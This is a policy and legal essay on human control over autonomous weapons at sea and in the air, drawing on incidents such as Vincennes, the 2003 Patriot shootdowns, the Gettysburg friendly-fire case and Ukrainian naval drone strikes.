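Suppose the column's infantry travel in two requisitioned buses behind the tanks. A commander who has identified the column and knows that soldiers are on board may attack the buses. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could attack only the tanks. Some targets would escape as a result, but that seems reasonable because a sensor cannot distinguish a bus full of soldiers from one full of commuters.

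A target's military nature is still not enough to make an attack on it lawful. A radar on the roof of a hospital emits the same signal as one in the desert, so the profile correctly identifies both, but it contains no information about the patients underneath. Somebody has to exclude the hospital by limiting the area or time of the attack, and that requires up-to-date knowledge of what is there.

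### Loitering munitions and software at the end of the flight

A loitering munition can shorten or lengthen the delay between the last human decision and the strike. If it has a camera and a working radio link, an operator can watch the target until the last seconds. If it searches alone for hours, the delay may be longer than for any artillery shell.

Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 types of loitering munition from public information and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They found that people operate most of them and must authorise each strike, but software increasingly finds, tracks and proposes the targets. Operators may therefore be approving attacks on targets they cannot check by eye. Bode and Watts were also concerned about the weapons' use against people and in populated areas, and about the wide effects of some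 of them. They called for people to assess each target in real time, limits on area and duration, and a ban on machine learning in targeting.

Their catalogue depends largely on what manufacturers disclose, and manufacturers aren't always consistent. In 2015, Harpy's maker told Saxon by email that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes", but the company's promotional video described Harpy as detecting and destroying enemy radars autonomously. Events on the battlefield are also hard to establish. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions, used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020, had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari observes that, even if the panel was right, its account doesn't show that the munitions carried out the whole process of selecting and validating targets on board.

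Jamming has since made software more important at the end of the flight. With terminal guidance, an operator marks a target on the video feed and the drone's computer steers the last stretch, even if the link fails. In July 2025, the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits. A month earlier, Ukraine's security service had used a related method when it launched small drones from lorries to attack bombers parked at Russian air bases. It said that operators flew the drones and that, when the signal was lost, software guided them along planned routes to designated targets.

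In both examples, a person still chooses the object. If the operator marks a vehicle one kilometre away and the drone flies at 100 km/h, the delay is 36 seconds, which is shorter than the flight of many artillery shells. Control changes more when the drone is allowed to look for a replacement if it loses the marked vehicle. The operator may not notice the difference on the screen, but is no longer deciding which particular object to attack. The Russian V2U drone appears to have made this change, since it reportedly picks out its own targets under jamming.

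Uncrewed combat aircraft, which are large enough to carry missiles, have so far followed the more cautious pattern in public tests. In December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter found and tracked the target, and an operator aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot. Combat would be far harder than this test against one drone in an empty range. If such aircraft flew in numbers against a column while the enemy jammed their links, commanders would have to decide in advance what the aircraft could attack on their own.

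Governments want to keep that option open. Just before the UN text was adopted in September 2026, Turkey, which is developing an uncrewed fighter, put its understanding of the text on record. It said the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has authorised, and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### Surrendering to an aircraft

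Once the first bombs hit the column, some of its soldiers may want to give up. A soldier facing infantry can drop his rifle and walk forward with his hands raised, but the crew of a tank may not know an aircraft is overhead until a munition arrives.

People have surrendered to aircraft nevertheless. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at a small American reconnaissance drone that was spotting for a battleship's guns, and American forces later took them prisoner. In Iraq in 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. The advice was too sweeping, as the Faylaka surrender had shown. Surrender to an aircraft can work if it is clear, somebody sees it in time, and the attacker can stop shooting. It helps if troops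 can reach the prisoners, or if a drone can lead them to friendly lines, as Ukrainian drones have done.

A fast jet several kilometres away meets few of these conditions. Its crew may not be able to see a white flag, and it may be too late to divert a bomb already in the air. Retreating isn't surrendering, so the attackers may lawfully keep bombing a column that has turned around. Tanks remain lawful targets after their crews surrender, but an attacker must spare the people standing beside them with their hands up, which is difficult with a weapon that recognises only the tank.

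Weapons that home in on heat or radio emissions cannot detect a surrender. The crew of a radar station could switch off the transmitter, leaving Harpy with no signal to follow, but a crew that intends to keep fighting would do the same to hide. The ICRC's warning that autonomous weapons may violate the protection of surrendering soldiers mainly concerns weapons aimed at people. The problem is smaller for weapons aimed at vehicles, but it remains because a strike on a tank usually kills the people inside.

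Commanders can plan to attack in two waves instead of releasing enough munitions to destroy all thirty vehicles at once. They can keep a drone over the road between waves and require someone to look at its pictures before ordering the second. The crews would then have a few minutes in which surrendering could save them.

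## Surface naval combat: decisions in seconds and ships among neutral traffic

A commander attacking a column on a road can pause between waves of the attack, but a warship's crew has no time to pause when a missile comes in low over the water. The guns are already set to automatic, and the officer at the screen can only stop them.

### How a warship shoots down a missile

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many navies carry as a last line of defence. The US Navy's own description, which Saxon quotes, has it searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, engaging and checking for a kill by itself. In automatic mode, the sequence runs roughly like this:

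1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship.
2. The computer measures the speed and course of each object and discards anything too slow to be a missile or certain to miss.
3. A second radar locks onto the most urgent of the remaining objects.
4. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim.
5. If the target breaks up, the gun turns to the next one.

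The crew chooses the mode, decides when to switch the gun on and can order it to hold fire, but nobody approves individual bursts. Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that the version on British ships can reportedly track six targets at once.

The Phalanx gun selects targets by their movement and cannot check whether they are friendly. In February 1991, the battleship Missouri had just released a cloud of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, when the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at the cloud and hit the Missouri with a few rounds.

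Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, works at much longer range and usually involves more people. Its radar detects an object, and the computer opens a "track", a running record of the object's position, speed and height. To identify the track, the ship transmits a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). Friendly aircraft also report their positions over a data link, Link 16. Operators add what they know from flight schedules and radio calls, and label the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. Someone then assigns a missile to it and fires. The crew can instead enter rules beforehand, for example about speed, height and course, and let the system fire on any track that meets them. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, says this automation "minimizes operator dependency".

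Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, explains in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the automatic modes exist for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators. Crews can return to manual control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area. Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile battery, offers the same choice. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, explains in his personal account *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode nothing launches until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

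### Thirty kilometres of warning

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. From a height *h*, the horizon is √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the radius of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius of about 8,500 km, a third larger than the real one. With *h* in metres, the distance is 4.12√*h* km. The ship can first detect the missile when the distance between them equals the radar's horizon distance plus the missile's.

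For a radar 25 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12(√25 + √5), or about 30 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 100 seconds. One flying at 900 metres per second covers it in about 33 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose that the ship needs 10 seconds to detect and track the missile, that its own interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and that it has to hit the missile at least 5 km away. Suppose also that it takes 5 seconds to see whether a shot has missed. These are round numbers for illustration, but they show how the time goes:

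| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 99 s | 33 s |
| Left after the interceptor's flight | 78 s | 23 s |
| Left after detection and tracking as well | 68 s | 13 s |
| Left if the ship keeps time for a second shot | 55 s | none |

An officer has about a minute to ask questions when facing the slower missile, but 13 seconds and one shot against the faster one. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* notes that crews in the Red Sea had seconds to decide about Houthi missiles. In January 2024, a Houthi missile got within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, roughly five seconds from impact.

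A higher radar can give much more warning. For an aircraft at 7,500 metres, the radar horizon for the same missile is about 365 km away, a distance the missile covers in about 20 minutes at 300 metres per second. Whether a person has time to decide therefore depends partly on whether the fleet has a working radar aircraft in the air.

### What a veto is worth

When an operator has only a veto, instead of having to authorise each shot, the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes. Navies accept the risk of hitting the wrong target because failing to stop a real attack can sink the ship. In May 1987, the American frigate Stark had its Phalanx on standby as an Iraqi jet approached. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

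A veto is useful only if the operator has information that the computer lacks. An officer can't discover much in 13 seconds, but can remember that two jets are due back about now. The veto's value therefore depends on what the officer learned in the hours before the attack, from the briefing and the flight schedule, and on whether anyone reported that the IFF was broken. It also depends on the officer staying alert in a job that an American general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

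Saxon argues that when weapons react too fast for anyone to intervene, their operators are effectively out of the loop. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had claimed that humans are never really out of the loop, because they decide when and where to use the weapon and with what settings. When Phalanx engages a sea-skimming missile, Saxon is right that the operators are effectively out of the loop for the last half-minute. But their earlier decision can be a good one, because hardly anything else flies towards a warship five metres above the waves at 900 metres per second, and the missile has nobody on board. The decision is much worse when the settings also fit an aircraft.

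### Aircraft that crews took for threats

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military jets also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

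The US Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a military one. The large displays did not show its altitude, so operators had to read the figures on smaller screens and work out whether it was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate had looked at the same track and decided it was not a threat. People were in the loop throughout and had correct data and minutes to decide, but they still made the fatal mistake. CNAS attributes the mistake to mental overload and suggests that better automation for combining the data might have prevented it.

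In the Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers were wrong and people accepted their output. One battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. Commanders wanted a further check before any more shots, so they told the batteries to stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby.

Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the launchers were in automatic mode, the first available one fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the strike killed the pilot. The standby order was supposed to put a human decision back into the process, but it failed because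 an officer had forgotten, or never knew, what switching the launchers to ready would do.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. The crews had done what the army trained them to do, and Hawley had warned in 1992 that the army was relying too much on the automatic mode. American rules already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice having somebody at the console was enough. Hawley concluded that with a poorly trained crew Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system".

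As a remedy, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

### The Gettysburg inquiry

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, two Super Hornet jets were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser Gettysburg, which ran the carrier group's air defence, mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers pulled them from the water. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

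The US Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Much of the equipment was faulty. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble, and that Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The IFF problem also involved a software fault that affected ships across the fleet. The navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis.

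The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the IFF malfunction. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so it labelled the two jets "unknown". Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning people who speak up when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

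A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. They also judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available. The navy had relieved the captain of command the previous January.

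Gettysburg largely met the standard of the hallway, because a person judged the target's status at the time, authorised the engagement, could have stopped it and answered for it afterwards. However, the captain did not have an accurate picture of the target.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) had identified this weakness after cataloguing 28 air defence systems and studying several accidents, including Vincennes and the Patriot cases. Bode and Watts argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, in "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They think control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and can question the system's conclusions. They want a treaty to make these conditions compulsory. The Gettysburg crew failed the first condition because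 nobody had told the new watch about the IFF.

CNAS draws nearly the opposite lesson from Vincennes and favours more automation, but the two lessons can be reconciled. Software that shows a crew that an aircraft is climbing helps them judge, whereas software that fires unless they object leaves them less time to do so. Accidents are also a biased sample, because correct decisions to hold fire seldom lead to long investigations. Gettysburg, for example, targeted a third jet that night and didn't fire.

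The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still reports concerns about the stability of the Aegis display software and the reliability of the hardware. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The F-16 investigation is still open. The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

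### Missiles that search for a ship

A navy attacking a ship beyond the horizon has much more time to decide, but the target moves while the missile is in flight.

The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service in the early 1980s. According to CNAS, a crew fired the missile along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If the missile found nothing there, it flew a search pattern over the area the ship could have reached since launch. During a half-hour flight, a ship steaming at 30 knots can move 28 km from its last known position, so it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,500 square kilometres. The enemy ship might be the only one in an area that size in the middle of the Atlantic, but in the Strait of Hormuz the same area could hold dozens of merchant ships.

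A search this wide changes the target from a particular object to a class of objects, as it did with the column. The United States never used the missile in combat and later withdrew it. Missiles with a more limited search can also hit the wrong ship. In May 1982, Argentine jets fired two Exocets at the British fleet near the Falklands. The missiles flew past the warships' decoys and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying military supplies.

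A data link can let a person regain control of a missile near the end of its flight. Saxon notes that newer versions of the American Harpoon allow human control over the final attack. Without a link, navies can limit the missile's search. The 2023 US directive on autonomy (annotated in CNAS 2023) requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. To comply, an anti-ship missile might ditch in the sea if it finds no target within ten kilometres of the expected position.

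### Armed boats without crews

Uncrewed boats packed with explosives have been used regularly as weapons since 2022. In *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom verified 43 attacks by armed uncrewed craft between 2019 and 2024. One took place in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024, and all but two of the 43 were in the Black Sea or the Red Sea. They also counted 60 development programmes in 17 countries, and almost half of the craft could carry weapons.

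Operators steer Ukraine's best-known boats, the Magura and the Sea Baby, from far away using cameras and satellite links. In 2025, Ukraine announced that Maguras armed with missiles had shot down two Russian fighters, and it presented a new Sea Baby with AI to help tell friend from foe. Software is therefore taking on part of the identification, but neither announcement shows that a boat has chosen its own target. Jamming gives both sides the same reason to try this as it does on land.

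There is less public evidence elsewhere. Yemen's Houthis used uncrewed boats, among other weapons, to sink the cargo ship Magic Seas in July 2025. In December 2026, the US military blamed Iran for launching aerial drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces in the Gulf. Outsiders can rarely establish from the wreckage whether an operator was steering at the end. García García and colleagues warn that information about attacks is often fragmentary, and left out attacks they couldn't verify.

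The case for automatic defence does not apply to these boats. A boat with a mast one metre above the water comes over a warship's radar horizon at about 25 km and, at 40 knots, takes 20 minutes to reach the ship. Waves may hide it until it is 5 km away, but the crew would still have four minutes, far longer than they have against a missile. The attacker has the same time to look at the target through the camera. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to leave people out of the decision to attack with a boat, or to fire on one that may belong to a fisherman.

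### Neutral ships and what a signature can't show

Most ships in a naval war zone are neutral. About 90 per cent of world trade travels by ship, according to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), and strategically important narrow waters are often the busiest. Warships must respect neutral vessels, hospital ships, scientific ships and ships carrying civilians.

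A neutral merchant ship can lose its protection, for example by carrying enemy troops or by resisting capture after trying to run a blockade. A navy normally checks whether this has happened by radioing the ship, ordering it to stop and sending sailors aboard to inspect its cargo and papers, which a missile can't do. In late 2026, the United States was blockading Iranian ports while also guiding merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, so it had to stop some tankers and protect others in the same waters.

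Navies sometimes declare an exclusion zone and warn other vessels to stay out. UNIDIR writes that a state may, under certain conditions, use such a zone to shift the responsibility for avoiding harm onto ships outside the conflict. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, is stricter and holds that declaring a zone doesn't free a navy from its legal duties inside it. The stricter view makes more sense, because a neutral freighter that drifts into the zone with a broken engine is still neutral. A zone reduces the number of ships that a weapon could hit by mistake, which makes it a useful form of prior control, but someone still has to check that other vessels have left.

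UNIDIR considered it possible for sensors to tell warships from protected vessels on the high seas with a high degree of certainty, partly from the sound of their engines, but had doubts about crowded waters. A ship's signature changes as parts wear out or are replaced, and new types of craft may appear faster than navies can catalogue them. Cameras and image recognition have improved since that assessment, and a warship's outline is distinctive.

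Even a perfect match shows only the type of ship. The US Navy's two large hospital ships, Mercy and Comfort, were built as oil tankers. The Geneva Conventions require such ships to be white with large red crosses, which radar can't detect. They also require governments to announce the ships' names in advance, but this helps only if somebody has added the ships to the weapon's library. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature works well here, since it would allow attacks on destroyers and rule out attacks on tankers.

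A signature would not solve every problem. In November 2025, Ukrainian Sea Baby naval drones struck two tankers in the Black Sea that were on their way to load Russian oil. Lawyers disagree about how directly oil exports must support a war for such ships to be lawful targets. A mistake may also start a new war. UNIDIR warns that an accidental attack on another country's warship at a tense moment could provoke retaliation.

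### Surrender and rescue at sea

The five requirements drawn from the hallway example extend only to the shot and who is accountable for it. At sea, the law also imposes duties that start or continue after the weapon has hit.

Warships must accept the surrender of an enemy vessel that signals it. A crew might haul down its flag, hoist a white one, stop the engines or take to the boats, and at night it might switch on all its lights. UNIDIR saw major technical obstacles to developing sensors that could recognise all these signals. Some of the signals are ambiguous even to people, since a ship may have stopped because its engine room is flooded. A crewed warship can ask by radio or signal lamp and wait for a reply, but a missile in its final dive can't.

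After an engagement, the parties must also take all possible measures to find and help the wounded and shipwrecked. Survivors of an attack on land are usually on solid ground and may be able to reach a hospital by road, but sailors in cold water may have less than an hour to live. When Magic Seas sank, a passing merchant ship rescued the crew of 22, but help might have come too late if the ship had sunk further from the shipping lanes.

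UNIDIR thought it unlikely that autonomous weapons would carry out rescues, because nobody is likely to design them for it, and room for survivors would cancel some of the advantages of having no crew. But the law requires the parties to the conflict to take all possible measures, and does not require each weapon to pick up survivors of its own attack. A crewed ship could follow behind, or someone could send the position to the nearest coastguard, as long as they knew that an attack had taken place, and where. The operator of a boat with a working video link knows both. If a weapon searches a large area alone and reports nothing, its own side cannot send help, however accurately the weapon picked its target.

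### Vessel or weapon

The duties that apply to an uncrewed craft depend partly on whether it is legally a vessel or a weapon. Most of the law of naval warfare is about vessels, and UNIDIR lists rescue and respect for surrender among a vessel's responsibilities. If the craft is a weapon, those duties fall on the people and ships that use it, as they would with a torpedo. Those people and ships must also ensure that the weapon can be used lawfully and doesn't endanger other ships' freedom of navigation.

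An uncrewed boat that rams a ship and explodes is closer to a torpedo, while one that patrols for weeks, fires missiles and returns to port is much more like a small warship. The distinction matters because the traditional law reserves attacks at sea for warships and military aircraft. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Some lawyers accept a commander and crew on shore, while others think a craft with nobody aboard can't qualify. The same Magura hull can serve as a bomb or a missile launcher on different missions, so its legal category might have to change with its use.

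Arms reporting has a similar gap. States can report transfers of warships to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but the category covers only vessels of at least 500 tonnes and smaller ones equipped to launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km. Most of the craft that García García and colleagues reviewed weigh 10 tonnes or less, so a state could transfer an armed fleet of them without the transfer appearing in the register.

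For human control, it would be safer to settle what duties people have when they use an uncrewed boat before deciding whether to call it a weapon or a vessel. Calling it a weapon makes clear that people are responsible for what it does, but could tempt a navy to treat rescue as somebody else's job. Calling it a vessel keeps rescue and surrender in view, but could suggest that the boat itself owes these duties, when only people can. In either case, a navy that sends one out should be able to name the person who will act if another ship surrenders or its crew ends up in the water.

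## Under water: weapons that cannot be reached after launch

An uncrewed boat on the surface can keep an antenna above water, so an operator hundreds of kilometres away can look through its camera and stop it. A craft normally loses that link when it dives. Operators then cannot see what it has detected or send it updates when something changes, so almost all human control has to come before launch.

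### Why radio fails and sound is slow

Seawater conducts electricity because it is salty. A radio wave passing through it creates small electric currents that turn the wave's energy into heat. At the low frequencies that navies use to reach submarines, a wave loses almost two-thirds of its strength every 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is the frequency in hertz. That is 1.8 metres at 20,000 hertz and 29 metres at 76 hertz. Low frequencies reach deeper but carry very little information. Sending them also requires a shore station with an enormous antenna, so a submerged weapon could receive these signals but not send them. Satellite navigation signals, which use frequencies above a billion hertz, fade within a few centimetres of seawater.

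Sound travels much further. An acoustic link needs only an underwater loudspeaker and microphone, but it has to work through the noise of ships and waves and through echoes from the surface and the seabed. The figures below are rough, because depth, temperature and noise make a large difference:

| Link | Reach | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation signal | A few centimetres of water | Nothing below that |
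| Radio at 20,000 hertz | 10 to 20 m deep | Up to a few hundred bits a second, one way |
| Radio at 76 hertz | 100 m deep or more | A few letters in a quarter of an hour, one way |
| Laser light | About 100 m in clear water | Millions of bits a second |
| Sound, short range | A few kilometres | Thousands of bits a second |
| Sound, long range | Tens of kilometres | Tens to hundreds of bits a second |

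At 200 bits a second, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than an hour to arrive. The operator would more likely receive a few numbers, such as the target's bearing, speed and probable type, and would have to trust the software that produced them. In *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, Bajon and Grand-Clément list maintaining real-time contact as one of the main technical problems of uncrewed craft, especially under water, although engineers have become better at filtering out the noise of the sea.

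Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message takes about 33 seconds to cross 50 km, and a reply takes as long again. In those 67 seconds, a target moving at 30 knots travels about 1 km. The weapon's own sonar keeps following the target, so only the operator's knowledge is out of date. The hunt for a submarine can also last hours, whereas the warship facing the faster missile had only 13 seconds. An operator with a reliable acoustic link could therefore approve an attack despite the delay, and might still have time to cancel it.

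Longer gaps in contact weaken human control far more. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* describes craft that could work alone for days, then surface to report their findings and collect new instructions. If such a craft makes contact once a day, a ship moving at 20 knots can travel almost 900 km between orders. If the ship could head in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area the size of the Mediterranean.

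The loss of satellite navigation also weakens the control a commander has before launch. A commander may restrict a weapon to a certain area, but a submerged craft has to estimate its position from its own movements, and small errors add up. If the error is half a per cent of the distance travelled, a craft that has gone 400 km may be 2 km from its estimated position. In a narrow strait, that could put it in a neutral country's waters, so the commander has to leave a margin around any boundary.

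### Contact that is impossible and contact that navies avoid

In 2015, UNIDIR distinguished between whether a navy can contact an underwater weapon and whether it wants to. The weapon may be too deep or too far away to reach. But the navy may also prefer silence, because an enemy could hear an acoustic signal, detect a mast above the water on radar, or jam or take over the link.

UNIDIR concluded that the greatest strategic advantage of these weapons, their silence after launch, may also be "the factor of greatest concern". Silence hides the weapon and protects it from interference, but it also prevents people from changing the mission, checking that the weapon works or finding it again. UNIDIR thought all three crucial for obeying the law of armed conflict and holding people accountable.

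Stealth conflicts most with human control when the weapon has to transmit. A weapon that only listens does not reveal itself, so stealth is a poor reason to leave out a receiver. A navy could broadcast a recall order by low-frequency radio, or by sound from a buoy, without exposing the weapon. The commander would not know whether the weapon had received the order, and the navy would need a secure code to stop an enemy from faking one. An unconfirmed recall would still be much better than none when a ceasefire begins.

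A commander who orders communications silence also chooses to give up control of the weapon, and should have to justify that choice, unlike a commander who loses contact because of the physical limits of underwater communication. A treaty that excused all weapons that are out of contact would give navies a reason to switch off the weapons' receivers.

### Torpedoes, mines and uncrewed submarines

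A submarine's crew fires a wire-guided torpedo at a target found with sonar. A thin wire unwinds behind the torpedo, carrying its sonar readings back and the operator's orders forward. At 50 knots, the torpedo takes about 13 minutes to cover 20 km, and the operator can redirect it or shut it down until just before it hits. This direct control works because the wire avoids the problem of sending signals through the sea. But the wire can snap, or the crew may have to cut it to escape, and the torpedo then continues with its own sonar. The crew therefore needs to know before firing what the torpedo will do if it loses the wire.

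Many homing torpedoes have no wire. A helicopter crew drops one near a suspected submarine, and the torpedo circles, sends out pulses of sound and steers towards an echo. People choose the place, the moment and settings such as a minimum depth, which keeps the torpedo away from surface ships. Nobody can recall it, but its fuel or battery runs out within minutes. Navies have used homing torpedoes since 1943. The German Zaunkönig steered towards propeller noise and could turn back on the U-boat that fired it, so the navy ordered crews to dive and stay silent after firing.

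An anchored mine hangs below the surface on a cable. Older models explode on contact. Modern mines may react to the change in water pressure as a ship passes or to the sound of its engine, as Finley, Toropin and McHugh (2026) explain in *Mine warfare and mind games*. The people laying a mine choose its position and trigger and, on some models, can set a counter to let the first few ships pass, but they don't choose which ship sets it off or when. In 1988, an Iranian mine in the Persian Gulf snapped the keel of the American warship Samuel B. Roberts and nearly sank it, according to Just Security. Some harbour defences have used mines connected by cable to the shore, which lets an operator switch them off. Withdrawing any other mine usually means sending someone to find it.

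CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is an American mine from the late 1970s that works much like the weapon on the seabed of the strait. A capsule anchored in deep water contains a homing torpedo and listens for submarines. Its computer compares each sound with a stored library of signatures and releases the torpedo when one matches. People choose where to lay the mine and which signatures to store. UNIDIR notes that nobody updates the signatures after the mine is in the water, and that no human is in the loop when it attacks. The last human decision can therefore come minutes or months before the attack, depending on when a submarine passes.

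Large uncrewed submarines can wait just as long and can also move. García García and colleagues report that some uncrewed craft have ranges of more than 1,000 km and that some can loiter for weeks or months in a low-energy mode. People decide on the mission, the area and the permitted targets, and can change all of these whenever the submarine is in contact with them. They can also recall the submarine then, but they cannot recall a torpedo it has fired or a mine it has laid. Permission to patrol should therefore be separate from permission to attack.

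A navy could let the submarine search alone but require it to surface and request authorisation before firing. This rule would be sensible for slow or stationary targets but would often fail against a moving ship. Surfacing, reporting and waiting for an answer would take half an hour, and a ship at 20 knots would travel 18 km in that time. Some uncrewed underwater craft can reach 15 knots, which is still too slow to catch up. The navy would have to accept missed targets or authorise attacks in advance.

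Governments are spending heavily on uncrewed underwater craft. García García and colleagues report that the United States planned to spend $1.9 billion on them between 2021 and 2025. In September 2025, Australia announced A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, which are uncrewed submarines for surveillance and strikes. China displayed large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing the same month. It is still unclear how anyone would authorise a strike by one of these craft while it is submerged.

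### The strike at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that underwater drones named Sub Sea Baby had blown up a Russian Kilo-class submarine moored at Novorossiysk, a naval base on the Black Sea. Russia denied any damage. An SBU video shows an explosion at the submarine's stern but no drone. The War Zone could not independently verify that the weapon was an underwater drone, although the SBU repeated the claim to the outlet (*Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine*, 2025). If it was one, the attack was probably the first of its kind.

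NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine* (2025) quotes the naval analyst H I Sutton, who thinks the drone had to pass ships and barges, go through the harbour entrance and then turn sharply back towards the berths. Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with ‘Sub Sea Baby’ drone* suggests that it probably followed programmed waypoints and then steered itself to the target. The video seems to come from a harbour camera that the Ukrainians had hacked, and green boxes label the ships in it, perhaps with the help of AI. Nobody outside the operation appears to know whether an operator used those pictures to guide the drone.

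Human control could have been good even if nobody could reach the drone after launch. The submarine was moored, so its position was not becoming less certain over time, and someone watching the camera could have confirmed before launch that it was still there. The remaining danger was that the submarine would leave and another vessel would take its berth, or that the drone would hit something else on the way. Sutton counted three Kilo-class submarines in the harbour. Even if the drone's sensors chose among them, people had picked a small group of warships at a known place.

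Control would be much weaker if the same drone were hunting a submarine at sea, because there would be no camera to check and the target could be anywhere. The comparison suggests that losing contact matters much less when the situation around the target is stable and somebody has looked at it recently.

### One hour in 1907

Governments first limited underwater weapons that act without people in 1907. Hague Convention VIII deals with "automatic submarine contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. In the preamble, as published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, the governments acknowledged that it was impossible to forbid such mines at the time, so they agreed on restrictions to protect peaceful shipping.

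Article I requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control" them, anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss.

UNIDIR describes the limit in the first rule as one hour after deployment, but in the treaty the hour begins only when control ends. A crew could presumably keep a floating mine active on a line for a day, and then for up to an hour after letting go. The convention doesn't define control, so it is less clear whether a crew that only watches a mine drift away still controls it. The rule still allows a weapon to keep working after human control ends, but for no more than an hour.

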